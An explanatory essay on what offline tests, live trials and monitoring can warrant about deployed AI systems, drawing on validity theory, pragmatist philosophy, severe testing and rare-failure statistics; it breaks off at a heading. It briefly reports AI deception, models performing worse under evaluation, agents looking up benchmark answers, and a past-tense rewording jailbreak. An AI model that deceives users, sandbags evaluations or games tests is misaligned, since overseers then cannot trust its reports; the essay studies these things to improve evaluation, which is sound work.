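# Evidence for claims about AI systems in deployment: offline tests, live trials and what each can warrant

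## What is being claimed about a deployed AI system?

Companies that release AI systems make public claims about how those systems will behave, for example that an assistant answers medical questions accurately or refuses to help people build weapons. Buyers rely on these claims when they choose a product. Regulators rely on test results too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test tasks, as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Most of the evidence for developers' claims comes from tests they ran before release. After release, users ask other questions, hold longer conversations and connect the product to software that the testers never saw. How well the test results still support a claim depends first on what the developer claimed.

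### Models, systems and deployments

A model is a computer program that has learned from data to turn inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. A system is a product that combines one or more models with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), tools such as web search, filters that block harmful text, and an interface. What users type also shapes what the system does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. Deployment means putting a system into operational use, and one model may be used in many deployments, each with its own users, purpose and connected software.

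The same fault looks different at each level. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, uses the example of hallucination, the fluent invention of facts. A general-purpose model may make up a historical event, a customer-service chatbot may make up a refund policy, and an agent (a system that takes actions on its own) may pay out the wrong refund. A high place on a public leaderboard does not show that a system is fit for a particular deployment, because the model may still fail once a company has attached its own data, filters and workflows. Testing the model alone can also make a system look worse than it is, because a filter may stop outputs that the bare model would have produced.

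### Where the evidence comes from

An offline test is an evaluation run before or apart from real use, on prepared, synthetic or recorded inputs. Benchmarks are offline tests, and so is red-teaming, in which people or automated attackers try to make the system misbehave. Offline tests are inexpensive to repeat and don't expose customers to harm.

In a live trial, researchers run a planned study of the system with real people or in real environments and measure what happens. They usually compare the system with no AI, an older model or usual practice. In a randomised controlled trial, they decide at random who gets the system.

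Monitoring after release means tracking a system in ordinary use through logs, complaints and incident reports, without assigning who gets it. Of these sources, only monitoring covers the deployment itself, and it starts only after users are exposed. Singapore AISI regards it as essential even after thorough testing, because the system's behaviour may shift as connected software, users' habits and the surroundings change.

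### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim is a **capability claim**, which says that the system can do X, as in "This assistant can solve graduate-level chemistry problems." An offline test can support such a claim well if the successes came from the ability in question, but they do not always. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents found the answers to cybersecurity challenges on blogs, or repaired a bug by looking up the later, corrected code. A claim that a system *cannot* do something is much harder to support. A failure may come from a missing tool, a badly worded prompt or a refusal, and Bengio and colleagues note that performance depends so heavily on the prompts and examples chosen that it is difficult to be highly confident in a "cannot".

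A **rate claim** states how often the system does X in ordinary use, such as "the assistant gives a wrong dose in 2% of its conversations with patients". *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template that fits such claims, the "[amount] of a [concept] in a [population] of [instances]". The evidence has to cover every part of this template, so it needs a sample that resembles the conversations patients will have and a fixed procedure for deciding what counts as a wrong dose. Monitoring supplies the sample most directly, but the logs are of little use if reviewers can't tell a wrong dose from a right one. An offline test can at best support a forecast of the rate.

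An **effect claim**, such as "Programmers who get this assistant finish their work sooner", compares what happens when people have a system with what would have happened without it. Records of people using the assistant cover only the first half of that comparison, and people's impressions are a poor substitute for the second. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which software developers believed that AI was making them more productive while it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. They also report studies in which developers with AI assistants completed certain tasks 20–30% faster. Both findings can be true for different people and different work, so anyone making an effect claim has to specify the users, the task and the comparator. The natural evidence for such a claim is a live trial. A model's accuracy when it works alone is not enough, since it does not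 reliably predict how well a person and the model perform together.

The last is the **rare-harm claim**, that the system will almost never do some grave thing, such as wiping a hospital's records. Good average behaviour is weak evidence for this claim. Stronger support must include very many occasions on which the harm could have happened, including hostile ones, and reasons to think that safeguards would hold on occasions nobody tried. Engineers assemble this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. One well-documented incident can seriously weaken the claim, while months without one may show only that the circumstances that would trigger the harm have not arisen. Bengio and colleagues observe that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists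 cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

### One claim, and four ways for it to fail

Suppose a developer announces that its assistant deceives users in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Before release, the developer ran the assistant through test conversations and had graders check each one for deception, and they found none.

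This is worded as a rate claim. If the assistant holds ten million conversations a day, it could deceive users in almost a thousand of them and the claim could still be true. A buyer who plans to use it for medical or financial advice will probably hear a rare-harm claim instead, and nothing in the announcement corrects that impression. Even as a rate claim, it can fail in four ways, each corresponding to a kind of validity.

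*Statistical validity* concerns whether the number of observations, and the way investigators sampled them, support a conclusion about the larger population. An assistant that deceives one user in a thousand would probably show no deception in a hundred conversations.

A result has *internal validity* if it came from the cause to which the investigators attribute it. In a trial, some other difference between the groups could explain the result. For example, programmers who volunteer to use an assistant may have been faster to begin with. In an offline test, Kirgis and colleagues apply the term to the inference from score to capability. If the assistant refused most of the test questions, its clean record on deception would result from the refusals.

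*Construct validity* is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. Graders who only look for factual errors measure accuracy rather than deception, because they count honest mistakes, which don't fit that definition, and miss carefully selected sets of true statements, which may well fit it. Chouldechova and colleagues describe such problems as slippage in the steps from a loose everyday concept to an explicit definition, then to instructions for graders, and finally to the resulting numbers.

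*External validity* is whether a result holds for people, settings and times outside the study. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. A developer that tested only the American questions would have had an accurate score for those questions but would have greatly overestimated how well the product would serve users in Ethiopia.

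Improving one kind of validity can weaken another. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) gives the example of a study in a working classroom, which is close to real life and therefore loses students who change classes or drop out halfway. A laboratory study avoids this problem, but its findings may hold only for a very narrow range of contexts.

### Matching the claim to the test

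Salaudeen and colleagues build these distinctions into a procedure for judging claims about AI, which they call a validity-centred framework. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by four of the same researchers, presents the procedure as three questions about what exactly is being claimed, what was tested, and whether and how the test result supports the claim.

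A claim about a deployed AI system may concern a criterion or a construct. Investigators can measure a criterion directly, such as accuracy on the problems in a particular algebra textbook. A construct, such as mathematical reasoning, is abstract, and they can measure it only through proxies. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that the system can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra goes only slightly beyond that result, while claiming that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert goes far beyond it.

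The kind of evidence changes as well:

- Where the claim concerns the very thing the test measured, the main questions are whether the test covered the relevant material (content validity) and whether the result carries over to other settings.
- Where it concerns a different criterion, someone has to show that the test score predicts that criterion. High marks on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, would need to go along with high marks on, say, real graduate examinations.
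- Where it concerns a construct, the score should also agree with other measures of the same construct and stay distinct from measures of different ones, such as memorisation. This calls for a worked-out account of how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable behaviour. For AI, Salaudeen and colleagues say, such an account is still missing.

So no test is valid or invalid in itself. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A limited test can still support a modest claim. The developer in the example can justifiably say that its graders, following their instructions, found no deception in the test conversations. The published claim extends this from the graders' verdicts to deception itself, and from the test conversations to everybody's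 conversations. Each extension needs its own support. If the graders' verdicts reliably predicted an outcome the buyer cares about, such as confirmed complaints from misled customers, the buyer could use them to predict that outcome without settling what deception is.

Under the framework, each kind of validity is marked as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and these marks are admittedly subjective judgements rather than calculated scores. The choice of marks can change the conclusion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applied an adapted version to 19 studies of properties that might let AI systems escape human control, with three raters and a majority vote. For situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the verdict was "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring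 made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have tipped it to "weakly plausible". The framework is therefore more useful for locating weaknesses in an argument than for measuring their severity.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They trace the gap to three limitations.

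Many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to measure. Models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly, and the test questions may have been in their training data. In some experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than in other settings.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to behaviour in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. The usual benchmarks did miss these errors, but a different offline test, built around upset or mistaken users, might have done better. They also cite a medical study in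 which models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. This example shows that failures occurred, but not how often.

Testers cannot think of everything. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training just by rewording harmful requests in the past tense.

Benchmark scores often overestimate how well agents will perform in deployment. An agent that does well under controlled conditions can fail when a pop-up advertisement appears. But Kirgis and colleagues also found scores that were too low. On some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. A buyer therefore cannot correct benchmark scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each one.

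The gap is wide for deception, the subject of the developer's claim. Uuk and colleagues had seven assessments to draw on for strategic deception, more than for any other property, but still rated the evidence only "weakly plausible". This means that the evidence points towards the property but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. The systems assessed date from mid-2025 or earlier. None of the 19 studies reached high external validity, largely because the settings were artificial. Uuk and colleagues argue that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly, so better funding would not solve the whole problem.

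## When is a conclusion about an AI system warranted?

Developers usually have to say how an AI system will behave before the evidence is complete. Suppose a developer claims that its assistant deceives users in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, after its graders checked 1,000 test conversations and found no deception. The claim is warranted if this inquiry entitles the developer to assert it. A warranted conclusion can still turn out false, and new evidence can remove the warrant. Philosophers disagree about where warrant comes from. Pragmatists base it on how inquiry resolves practical difficulties, while several philosophers of experiment base it on what a test could have revealed.

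### Doubt and belief

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Peirce described belief as a habit that prepares people to act in a certain way when the occasion arises, and doubt as an uneasy state that makes them inquire until they reach a belief. A hospital will let patients use the assistant alone if it believes the assistant is honest, and will have nurses check the answers if it doubts this. In a manuscript, Peirce added that doubt has degrees. Someone who suspects an insurance company may fail will still buy a policy, but only at a lower price.

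Peirce held that inquiry aims only at settling opinion. People can do this by clinging to what they already think, letting an institution dictate what to think, or adopting whatever seems agreeable to reason. Peirce granted that each of these methods has its conveniences, but none gives any reason why the resulting belief should match the facts, and each becomes harder to sustain once people notice that others believe differently. In the method of science, the outcome depends on something "upon which our thinking has no effect". It is also the only method that a person can follow wrongly. A company that repeats its safety claim until staff and customers stop asking has settled opinion and, judged only by how firmly it holds to the claim, has made no mistake.

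Peirce also thought that inquiry requires real doubt, and that writing down a question does not create it. This is a problem for safety testing, because a developer that feels no doubt has no motive to look for problems. In *Lessons from Pragmatism for Philosophers of Science*, David Stump disagrees with Peirce and suggests that people should inquire especially when they are complacent. His reason is fallibilism, the view that any belief could be wrong, which he takes to be Peirce's main lesson. Accepting that any belief could be wrong is different from doubting a particular claim, so a fallibilist can say that she knows a system is safe and still leave the question open to further inquiry.

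### Dewey on inquiry

John Dewey argued in *Logic* (1938) that anyone who acts is fallible because their methods come from past conditions, while the consequences they want lie in the future. The methods succeed to the extent that the new conditions resemble the old ones, or that people can adapt the methods. A developer that builds its test from last year's conversations is fallible for the same reason, however carefully it works.

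Dewey defined inquiry as the controlled transformation of an indeterminate situation into a determinate one. Matthew Brown, in *John Dewey's Logic of Science* (2012), stresses that an indeterminate situation is an objective feature of how people and their surroundings interact, not just a feeling of puzzlement, and that people may not notice they are in one. Inquirers first have to work out what the problem is.

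For example, a hospital pharmacist notices that patients keep arriving convinced that their new drug has no side effects. Nobody yet knows whether the patients misremember, the leaflet is unclear or the AI assistant has misled them. The staff read the logs and see that the assistant's answers leave out side effects, which gives them a problem to work on. Someone suggests that this happens when patients sound anxious. If so, asking the same question in a calm tone should produce the full list. The staff ask it both ways and find the difference. They then change the assistant's instructions and check that later patients leave properly informed. Dewey held that facts and ideas develop together in this way, as reasoning works out what an idea implies and an experiment puts it into practice. In his account, a judgement closes the inquiry only when the difficulty has been resolved.

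Dewey called the result of inquiry "warranted assertibility" and preferred the phrase to "truth" and "knowledge". *Warranted Assertibility*, a short reference text, explains that an assertion has this status when both its grounds and its consequences adequately justify it in its circumstances. The grounds are the evidence for the assertion, and the consequences concern how reliably it guides people. Before release, the developer has some grounds, from 1,000 clean conversations, but hardly any record of what happens to people who rely on the claim. It may assert something provisionally, but the inquiry is not finished.

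The definition is incomplete because it describes only inquiry that succeeds, a point Brown credits to Browning, another Dewey scholar. A test programme that ends with the graders still disagreeing about what they saw is surely inquiry too, although it warrants very little.

### Russell's objection

In *A History of Western Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell (1945) thought that Dewey had confused truth with usefulness. He imagined a general whose reconnaissance planes report enemy preparations. By common sense, the reports are true if the enemy made those preparations, even if the general then loses the battle. On Russell's reading, Dewey could call them only satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and would have to wait for the result of the battle to decide which. A follower of Dewey would have to decide whether he had drunk coffee at breakfast by trying out both beliefs and seeing which suited him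 better. Someone who disliked the fact that Caesar crossed the Rubicon could, with enough power, arrange a society in which denying it was warranted. By the same reasoning, a developer could call its claim about deception warranted because the claim sold the product.

Dewey had already answered an earlier version of this charge in "Propositions, Warranted Assertibility, and Truth" (1941). He complained that Russell had turned a doubtful situation into a personal doubt, and the doubt into private discomfort, so that any belief that relieved the discomfort would be acceptable. The consequences Dewey meant were those of the operations that inquirers carry out to solve a problem. An answer is satisfactory if it meets the conditions the problem sets, as a key fits a lock. His earlier book, *Logic*, supports this account. In it he wrote that emotion and desire "cook the evidence", and that beliefs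 are logically grounded only when inquirers stop such personal factors from taking effect. To check whether someone had drunk coffee, a follower of Dewey would therefore look for a consequence of drinking it, such as a dirty cup, rather than for contentment, which is at most a consequence of believing that one drank it.

This seems a good answer to the coffee example, but it does not address another point Russell made. He observed that people usually discover their false beliefs through surprise, but not always. A man walking in a thunderstorm may think lightning is very unlikely to strike him, and if it kills him, he feels no surprise. Successful deception has a similar effect on the evidence. If the assistant misleads people skilfully, they do not complain, buyers stay content and the claim appears to be guiding everyone well. A record of use without complaints therefore supports the claim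 only if somebody has made sure that deception would show up in it.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, built an account of evidence on this thought. She developed it in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and in later work with the economist Aris Spanos. A hypothesis H passes a severe test with data *x* if two conditions hold:

1. The data *x* fit H.
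2. If H were false, the test would very probably have produced data that fit H less well than *x* does.

Severity is the probability in the second condition. It depends on the test, the result and the claim together, so the same data can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. If a method had little or no chance of exposing a flaw, Mayo does not count a pass as even weak evidence. She calls such cases "bad evidence, no test".

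For the developer, H is the claim that the assistant deceives users in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If H is false, the true rate is at least 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one deception in *n* independent conversations is then at least

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

For 1,000 conversations this comes to about 9.5%. An assistant that deceived exactly 1 user in 10,000 would have had a more than 90% chance of producing the same result, so H has not passed a severe test. The same conversations do severely test the weaker claim that the rate is below 1 in 100, since at that rate the developer would almost certainly have seen a case. To reach 95% severity for H, the developer would need about 30,000 conversations with no deception.

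These figures hold only if the graders catch every deception and the test conversations are a random sample of those the claim covers. If the graders catch only half, the severity of 30,000 clean conversations drops from 95% to about 78%.

Colin Howson, a Bayesian philosopher of science, objected that a claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false. For example, a disease might affect 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it might catch every case but give a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. When someone tests positive, the hypothesis that she is ill has passed with 95% severity. Yet only about 2% of people who test positive are ill, because healthy people far outnumber the sick. Mayo replied that the 2% is how often such hypotheses are true in a population, not a measure of how well this one has been tested. The disagreement matters if the developer's earlier assistants often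 deceived people. Howson would count that history directly against the new claim, whereas Mayo could use it to decide where to test harder but would not turn it into a probability that the claim is true.

### Learning by intervening

Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experimenters often gain confidence by manipulating things as well as by checking predictions. In one of his main examples, microscopy, biologists trust what they see in a cell partly because they can inject fluid into it and watch the effect. They also find the same dense bodies in blood platelets with two kinds of microscope that work on different physical principles. In another of Hacking's examples, technicians draw a large grid, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see, and then view it under the microscope. They see the pattern they drew, so it would be very odd if the pattern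 were an artifact of the microscope. Stump draws on Hacking to argue that definitions and basic laws do not settle what is true in an empirical science, so scientists have to build things and intervene.

A developer can have people write deceptive replies, mix them in with the test conversations and count how many its graders find. It can then measure how much deception the graders catch instead of assuming they catch all of it. The developer can also change one condition at a time, for example by telling the assistant that it must meet a sales target, and see whether the graders report more deception. If they report none whatever the developer does, that result shows little about the assistant.

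An intervention of this kind shows that a measurement responds to what it should, and sometimes it also shows what causes the behaviour. It does not establish how often that cause is present when customers use the product.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

A person sees a spinning copper disk come to rest between the poles of a magnet and concludes that every copper disk would do the same. Peirce used this example to show that such an inference relies on a principle, in this case that what is true of one piece of copper is true of another. He remarked that the principle is much safer for copper than for brass. Brass is an alloy whose composition varies. Conversations with an AI system vary too, so generalizing from one to others is less safe than it is for copper.

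In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argue that even a perfect trial establishes only that a policy worked where it was tried, for the people in the trial. To conclude that it will work somewhere else, someone has to show that the policy can play the same causal role there and that the support factors, the other things a cause needs to produce its effect, are present. In a randomised trial in Tennessee, where there were enough qualified teachers and enough space, children in smaller classes learned more. When California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, it had to find thousands of teachers quickly and take over rooms that schools had used for other things, and the results were disappointing.

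The assistant's clean record may also depend on support factors. Perhaps the test conversations were short, or the system prompt told the assistant to admit uncertainty, or nobody in the test stood to gain from a misleading answer. A buyer who rewrites the prompt so that the assistant sells insurance removes at least one of these. Running more of the original conversations would not reveal the problem. Somebody has to work out which conditions the good behaviour depended on and check whether those conditions hold in the new setting.

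Daniel Steel pointed out in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) that such checking threatens to be circular, a problem he named the extrapolator's circle. To know that a result carries over from a model to a target, one has to know that the two are alike in the relevant causal respects, but anyone who already knew that much about the target would not need the model. Steel's solution is to learn how the process works in the model, identify the stages where the target is most likely to differ, and compare only those. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. By comparing how rats, mice and humans process the poison, researchers could judge, without giving it to people, that rats were the better guide to humans.

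This can work for parts of an AI system. If the test and the hospital differ mainly in the database that the assistant searches, the developer can compare what the two databases return before the assistant misinforms any patient. It works less well where the difference may lie inside the model. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) notes that even full access to a neural network's connections and weights does not necessarily show anyone, including its designers, how it reaches its outputs. Without some knowledge of that process, it is hard to tell which stages to compare.

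### How much evidence is enough?

How much evidence a developer needs before it stops testing depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Rudner argued for the general point in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough, and the evidence alone cannot settle how strong it needs to be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. Most people would demand far more evidence about the drug, because a mistake about it would be far worse. Philosophers now call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

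Suppose relying on the deception claim does harm *A* if the claim is false, and refusing to rely on it does harm *B* if it is true. Relying on the claim has the lower expected harm when the probability that it is true exceeds *A* / (*A* + *B*). This threshold is 80% if *A* is four times *B*, as it might be for an assistant that recommends films, and 99% if *A* is 99 times *B*, as it might be for one that advises on drug doses.

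Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that the calculation shows why scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is rather than accept or reject it. Other people can then weigh that probability against the consequences of being wrong in their own decisions. The same hypothesis bears on many decisions with very different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance could be right for all of them. This approach is appealing for AI because a hospital and a film service could reasonably reach opposite decisions from the same probability.

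Rudner had anticipated this argument, replying that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that 95% is the right figure. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that holding a degree of confidence is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. Heather Douglas raised a more practical difficulty in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000). She examined studies of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which pathologists read the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Whoever classifies a borderline slide is choosing which mistake to risk, and does so before anyone calculates a probability. The developer's graders make the same kind of choice when an answer is accurate but leaves out something the user would have wanted to know.

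Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore less clear-cut than it seems, but the developer can still follow much of it by publishing the number of conversations, the grading instructions, the number of borderline cases, and the results under a stricter and a looser rule. A buyer with more to lose can then use the stricter count.

### Where the verdicts differ

These accounts largely agree that the developer may not yet make the published claim on the basis of its 1,000 conversations. They differ when the evidence improves. Suppose the developer collects 30,000 clean conversations, sampled at random from people using a general chat app, and its graders catch every deception planted among them. A hospital then wants to use the assistant to advise patients.

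| Basis for the verdict | The claim about the chat app | The claim about the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Has passed at about 95% | Has not faced a severe test |
| Intervention | The graders can detect deception of the planted kinds | The graders need a new check with medical deceptions |
| Support factors and mechanisms | Holds while users, prompt and tools stay much the same | Depends on which conditions the hospital changes |
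| Inductive risk | Probably enough for casual use | Needs stronger evidence, because a mistake could injure someone |
| Dewey's theory of inquiry | Warranted for now, subject to how well it guides people | A new situation that needs its own inquiry |

The reason the two columns differ depends on the standard applied. On grounds of severity or support factors, the hospital lacks evidence about its own patients, and would lack it even if mistakes were harmless. A developer could not supply that evidence by running another 100,000 chat-app conversations. Inductive risk would give the hospital a reason to hold back even if the 30,000 conversations had been with its own patients, because a 95% chance of exposing a false claim may be too low where errors can injure people.

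### Does pragmatism favour the developer?

Russell's worry applies to commercial AI developers. If warrant depends on the purpose of an inquiry, a developer that chooses the purpose can apparently choose one for which its existing evidence is sufficient.

In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, the philosopher Carole Lee (2026) offers pragmatists a defence. She writes about AI tools that assess scientific research, but her argument extends easily to tests of AI systems. On her account, a pragmatist judges a measure by how reliable it is for a specific purpose. Economists, for instance, measure consumer prices in more than one way. One index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods and may suit estimates of basic living costs. Another allows for people switching to cheaper goods that serve them equally well, and is better for adjusting social security benefits. Asking which index measures the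 one true price level does not help with either task.

Lee, following Cartwright and others, describes a mistake called "inference by false ascent". People take a measure designed for one concrete purpose, redescribe it as a measure of something more abstract, and then apply it to other concrete purposes that the abstract term happens to cover. For example, the journal impact factor was first used to help librarians decide which journals to buy. People then treated it as a measure of "scientific impact", and later used it to rate individual researchers.

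Lee's main case is a set of machine-learning models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published in 2020 to predict whether a study's findings would replicate. They trained the models on 96 psychology studies and tested them on 317 others, with accuracies between 0.65 and 0.78. They measured success by the replication teams' verdicts, which counted 39% of the training studies as replicated. Those verdicts closely matched whether the new study alone gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. When researchers combined the data from each original study and its replication, 68% showed a significant effect in the original direction. Many epidemiologists would use the combined data to decide how much confidence a finding deserves. But Yang and colleagues presented their models as predicting "replicability" in general, and suggested using them to improve confidence in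 findings.

Similarly, a deception score could be taken to show more than it measures. Suppose a developer counts the false statements that its graders noticed in chat-app conversations. Its marketing department calls this count a measure of honesty, and a hospital concludes that the assistant will tell patients everything important about their drugs. This example meets all three conditions that Lee says encourage the error. People disagree about how to measure deception. A score is easily reused when a model moves from one product to the next. And designers may choose a measure because it gives them plenty of data, and false statements provide more data than misleading omissions. Lee adds that reusing a score is not always a fallacy, because a measure can turn out to be reliable for the new purpose too, but the hospital would have to show that this one is.

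Lee also explains who should scrutinise the purpose. She takes four norms for a scientific community from the philosopher Helen Longino: public places for criticism, members who respond to criticism by changing their views or improving their case, shared standards for settling disputes, and a real diversity of perspectives. She adds a further norm, Critically Engaged Pragmatism, that scientists should vigorously examine both what a tool is for and how reliable it is for that purpose. A developer that privately chooses the purpose, the test and the pass mark falls well short of this norm. Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may properly affect how much evidence people demand but may not take the place of evidence, so a developer's wish to launch in the spring is no reason to think its assistant is honest.

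Under Dewey and Lee's version of pragmatism, a conclusion is not warranted just because it is convenient. But the safeguards against this can fail in practice. Lee accepts that Longino's norms will not resolve every dispute, and that scientists can do less with commercial models whose workings they cannot inspect or change. Philosophers Lee draws on also differ about who should take part in the discussion. Longino has scientific communities debate their own goals, whereas Julian Reiss would have the public as a whole decide the purposes of measures that inform public policy. For an AI medical assistant, Reiss's approach seems more suitable, because most of the patients who would suffer from a poor choice of purpose are not scientists.

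### Safety claims as fallible knowledge

Engineers already work with claims they expect to revise. Kaas and Habli argue that a statement such as "this system is acceptably safe" expresses fallible knowledge when a sound safety case supports it. The supporting argument is informal and, unlike a mathematical proof, allows for exceptions. Later information can defeat its conclusion even if everyone involved reasoned well.

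A system that predicts when intensive-care patients are ready to come off a ventilator may be acceptably safe in one hospital when appropriately trained staff use it. Moving it to another hospital, or letting untrained staff use it, may undermine the claim that it is safe. If developers trained it on patients at King's College Hospital in London, it might systematically misjudge patients in Tokyo. The argument for its safety also has to suit the audience. One developer can tell another that the system is safe because it scored 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy, but a clinician may need to hear what the measure is and why a high score is relevant to safe operation.

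Kaas and Habli separate the facts about safety from the value judgements. It is a matter of fact whether a lift's cables can bear a hundred times the expected load, but a value judgement whether they ought to bear a thousand times. They say that people make the value judgements when they set the threshold, before anyone calls the lift safe enough. Rudner's argument suggests that a value judgement remains, because someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to show that the cables meet the threshold. Kaas and Habli partly allow for this, since they accept that two people may disagree about whether the same evidence meets a requirement, and they defend the separation as a conceptual one.

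A safety claim also needs more than warrant to count as knowledge. On the reliabilist view that Kaas and Habli adopt, a person knows something only if it is true and a reliable process produced their belief in it. Suppose that logs from the chat app later show one deception in every 2,000 conversations. Dewey could say that the developer's claim was warranted until the logs came in. Russell would insist that it was false from the beginning, and on Kaas and Habli's definition the developer never knew it. These judgements are compatible, and all of them matter to the buyer, because a developer can act properly and still be wrong.

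The developer can publish, next to the claim, the changes that would make it unwarranted. For the deception claim, these might include a new system prompt, a different group of users, much longer conversations, or a new check in which the graders miss planted deceptions. A hospital whose plans include one of these changes can see that the claim doesn't cover its case before the system misleads any patient.

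## How much does a clean test result show?

A test result is clean if the testers saw no failures. The developer that advertises fewer than 1 deception in 10,000 conversations saw none in 1,000 test conversations. This result is evidence against high rates of deception, and a short calculation shows how high the rate could still be.

### The rule of three

As in the severity calculation, a system that fails independently in a share *p* of conversations gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as *p* rises. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

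(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. The 95%, like severity, is a property of the test, not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound.

The table applies the rule to an assistant that holds ten million conversations a day.

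| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% (1 in 174) | 57,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% (1 in 334) | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 10 |

The developer's 1,000 conversations are consistent with a rate thirty times the one it advertises. The first row uses the size of AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests.

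Even the last row may not be reassuring if each failure is serious. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in a million queries would occur about a thousand times a day. A test with 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of showing it.

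### How far a clean result should move belief

A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a result is under one hypothesis as under another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this ratio to work out which safety claims a test can support. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its mathematics is elementary and its main calculations are correct.

Kaur compares a system that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 with one that fails on 1 in 2,000. The worse system would get through 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time, and the better one 77% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. After seeing 520 prompts without a failure, someone who thought the tested system was equally likely to be either one should lower the probability that it is the worse one from 50% to 44%.

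The evidence is weak only partly because these two rates are close together. Even if the better system never failed, the ratio would still be 0.59, and the probability that the tested system is the worse one would fall only to 37%.

To bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ, a tester needs about

*n* ≈ −ln τ / (*p*(1 − *r*))

clean trials, where *p* is the worse failure rate and *r* is the better rate divided by the worse one. For a worse rate of 1% and a better rate of half that, cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts, so a benchmark with 520 is large enough. For a worse rate of 1 in 10,000 it takes about 46,000. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. They can provide good evidence about common failures.

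The choice of τ depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe system would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable, τ should be 0.01. The tester then needs 915 clean prompts for a rate of 1%, and about 92,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

A tester with a fixed budget can rearrange the formula to find the lowest failure rate for which a clean result would meet the standard. With at most 100,000 trials and a standard that only requires halving the odds, that rate is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur calls the furthest that one result can move the odds within a given budget its "evidential ceiling". For rarer failures, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about how many trials testers can run. For a developer able to run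 ten million, the lowest rate would be a hundred times lower.

### One failure against a clean sheet

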